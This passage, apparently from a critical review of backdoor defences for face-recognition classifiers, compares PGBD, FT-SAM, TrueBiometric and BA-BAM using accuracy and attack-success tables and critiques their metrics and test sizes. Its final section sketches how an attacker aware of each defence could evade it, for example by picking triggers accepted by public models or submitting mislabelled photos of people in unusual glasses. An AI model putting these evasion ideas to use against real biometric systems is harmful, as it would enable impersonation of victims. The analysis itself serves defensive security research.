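| Sunglasses | 93.3 / 86.2 | 98.3 / 74.5 | 89.4 / 26.0 | 71.7 / 5.0 |
| Tattoo | 78.4 / 72.1 | 92.3 / 31.9 | 92.3 / 9.2 | 86.5 / 2.4 |
| Masks | 69.2 / 99.7 | 73.1 / 21.1 | 75.9 / 48.2 | 63.5 / 3.3 |

PGBD leaves an ASR of 5% or less for all three triggers, but it lowers clean accuracy by 21.7 points with sunglasses. The paper's combined score obscures much of this loss because it averages the fraction of clean accuracy kept and the fraction of ASR removed, which for sunglasses gives (0.77 + 0.94) / 2 = 0.86. FT-SAM scores 0.83, although it keeps far more clean accuracy and lets through five times as many attacks, and an operator might reasonably reject both methods.

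The face tests also seem to be small. Many of the accuracies are exact multiples of 1/60 for sunglasses and 1/52 for the other triggers, which suggests about 60 and 52 clean test images. If so, the tattoo model's eight-point gain under PGBD is only about four photographs, while the sunglasses loss is 13 out of 60, which is harder to attribute to chance.

The paper presents PGBD as the first defence against semantic triggers, meaning realistic objects that fit the scene, but this overlooks Februus, which had already removed a tattoo trigger from a face classifier. PGBD's results on sunglasses and masks are more original. The paper doesn't report BA, so it is unclear how often the repaired models correctly identify people wearing the triggers.

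### Attackers who know the defence

The three defences avoid different costs of purification, but each needs something an ordinary purifier does without.

| Defence | What it changes | Main requirements | Face test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueBiometric | flagged images | true labels, a clean classifier | 200 faces, 27 poisoned; makeup and a hidden-trigger patch |
| BA-BAM | flagged training images | control of training | 12 people; a hidden-trigger patch |
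| PGBD | the model's weights | access to the model, clean images | ten people per trigger; sunglasses, a tattoo, masks |

All the face tests use classifiers, and none includes an attacker who designs the trigger to get past the defence.

TrueBiometric looks especially exposed to such an attacker, because its five models are public. The attacker can test different shades of lipstick or styles of glasses on them and pick one that at least three accept. Against BA-BAM, the attacker can avoid the hidden-trigger method and contribute ordinary photographs of people in unusual glasses, all labelled with the victim's name. Those photographs contain no computed disturbance for the detector to find, although a person checking the labels might notice.

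An adaptive attack tested against PGBD on CIFAR-10 trains the network to give triggered images features similar to those of clean images. With a patch trigger, PGBD reduced ASR from 98.1% to 0.3% and raised CA slightly. With a WaNet warp, it reduced ASR from 93.2% to 0.4%, but CA fell from 85.2% to 74.6%. This attack targets defences that look for clusters of poisoned images, whereas PGBD looks for movement towards the target class. An attacker who controls training could instead penalise that movement, so that the trigger reaches the target label by a less direct route through the network's features. It is an open question whether this would work on a face model.
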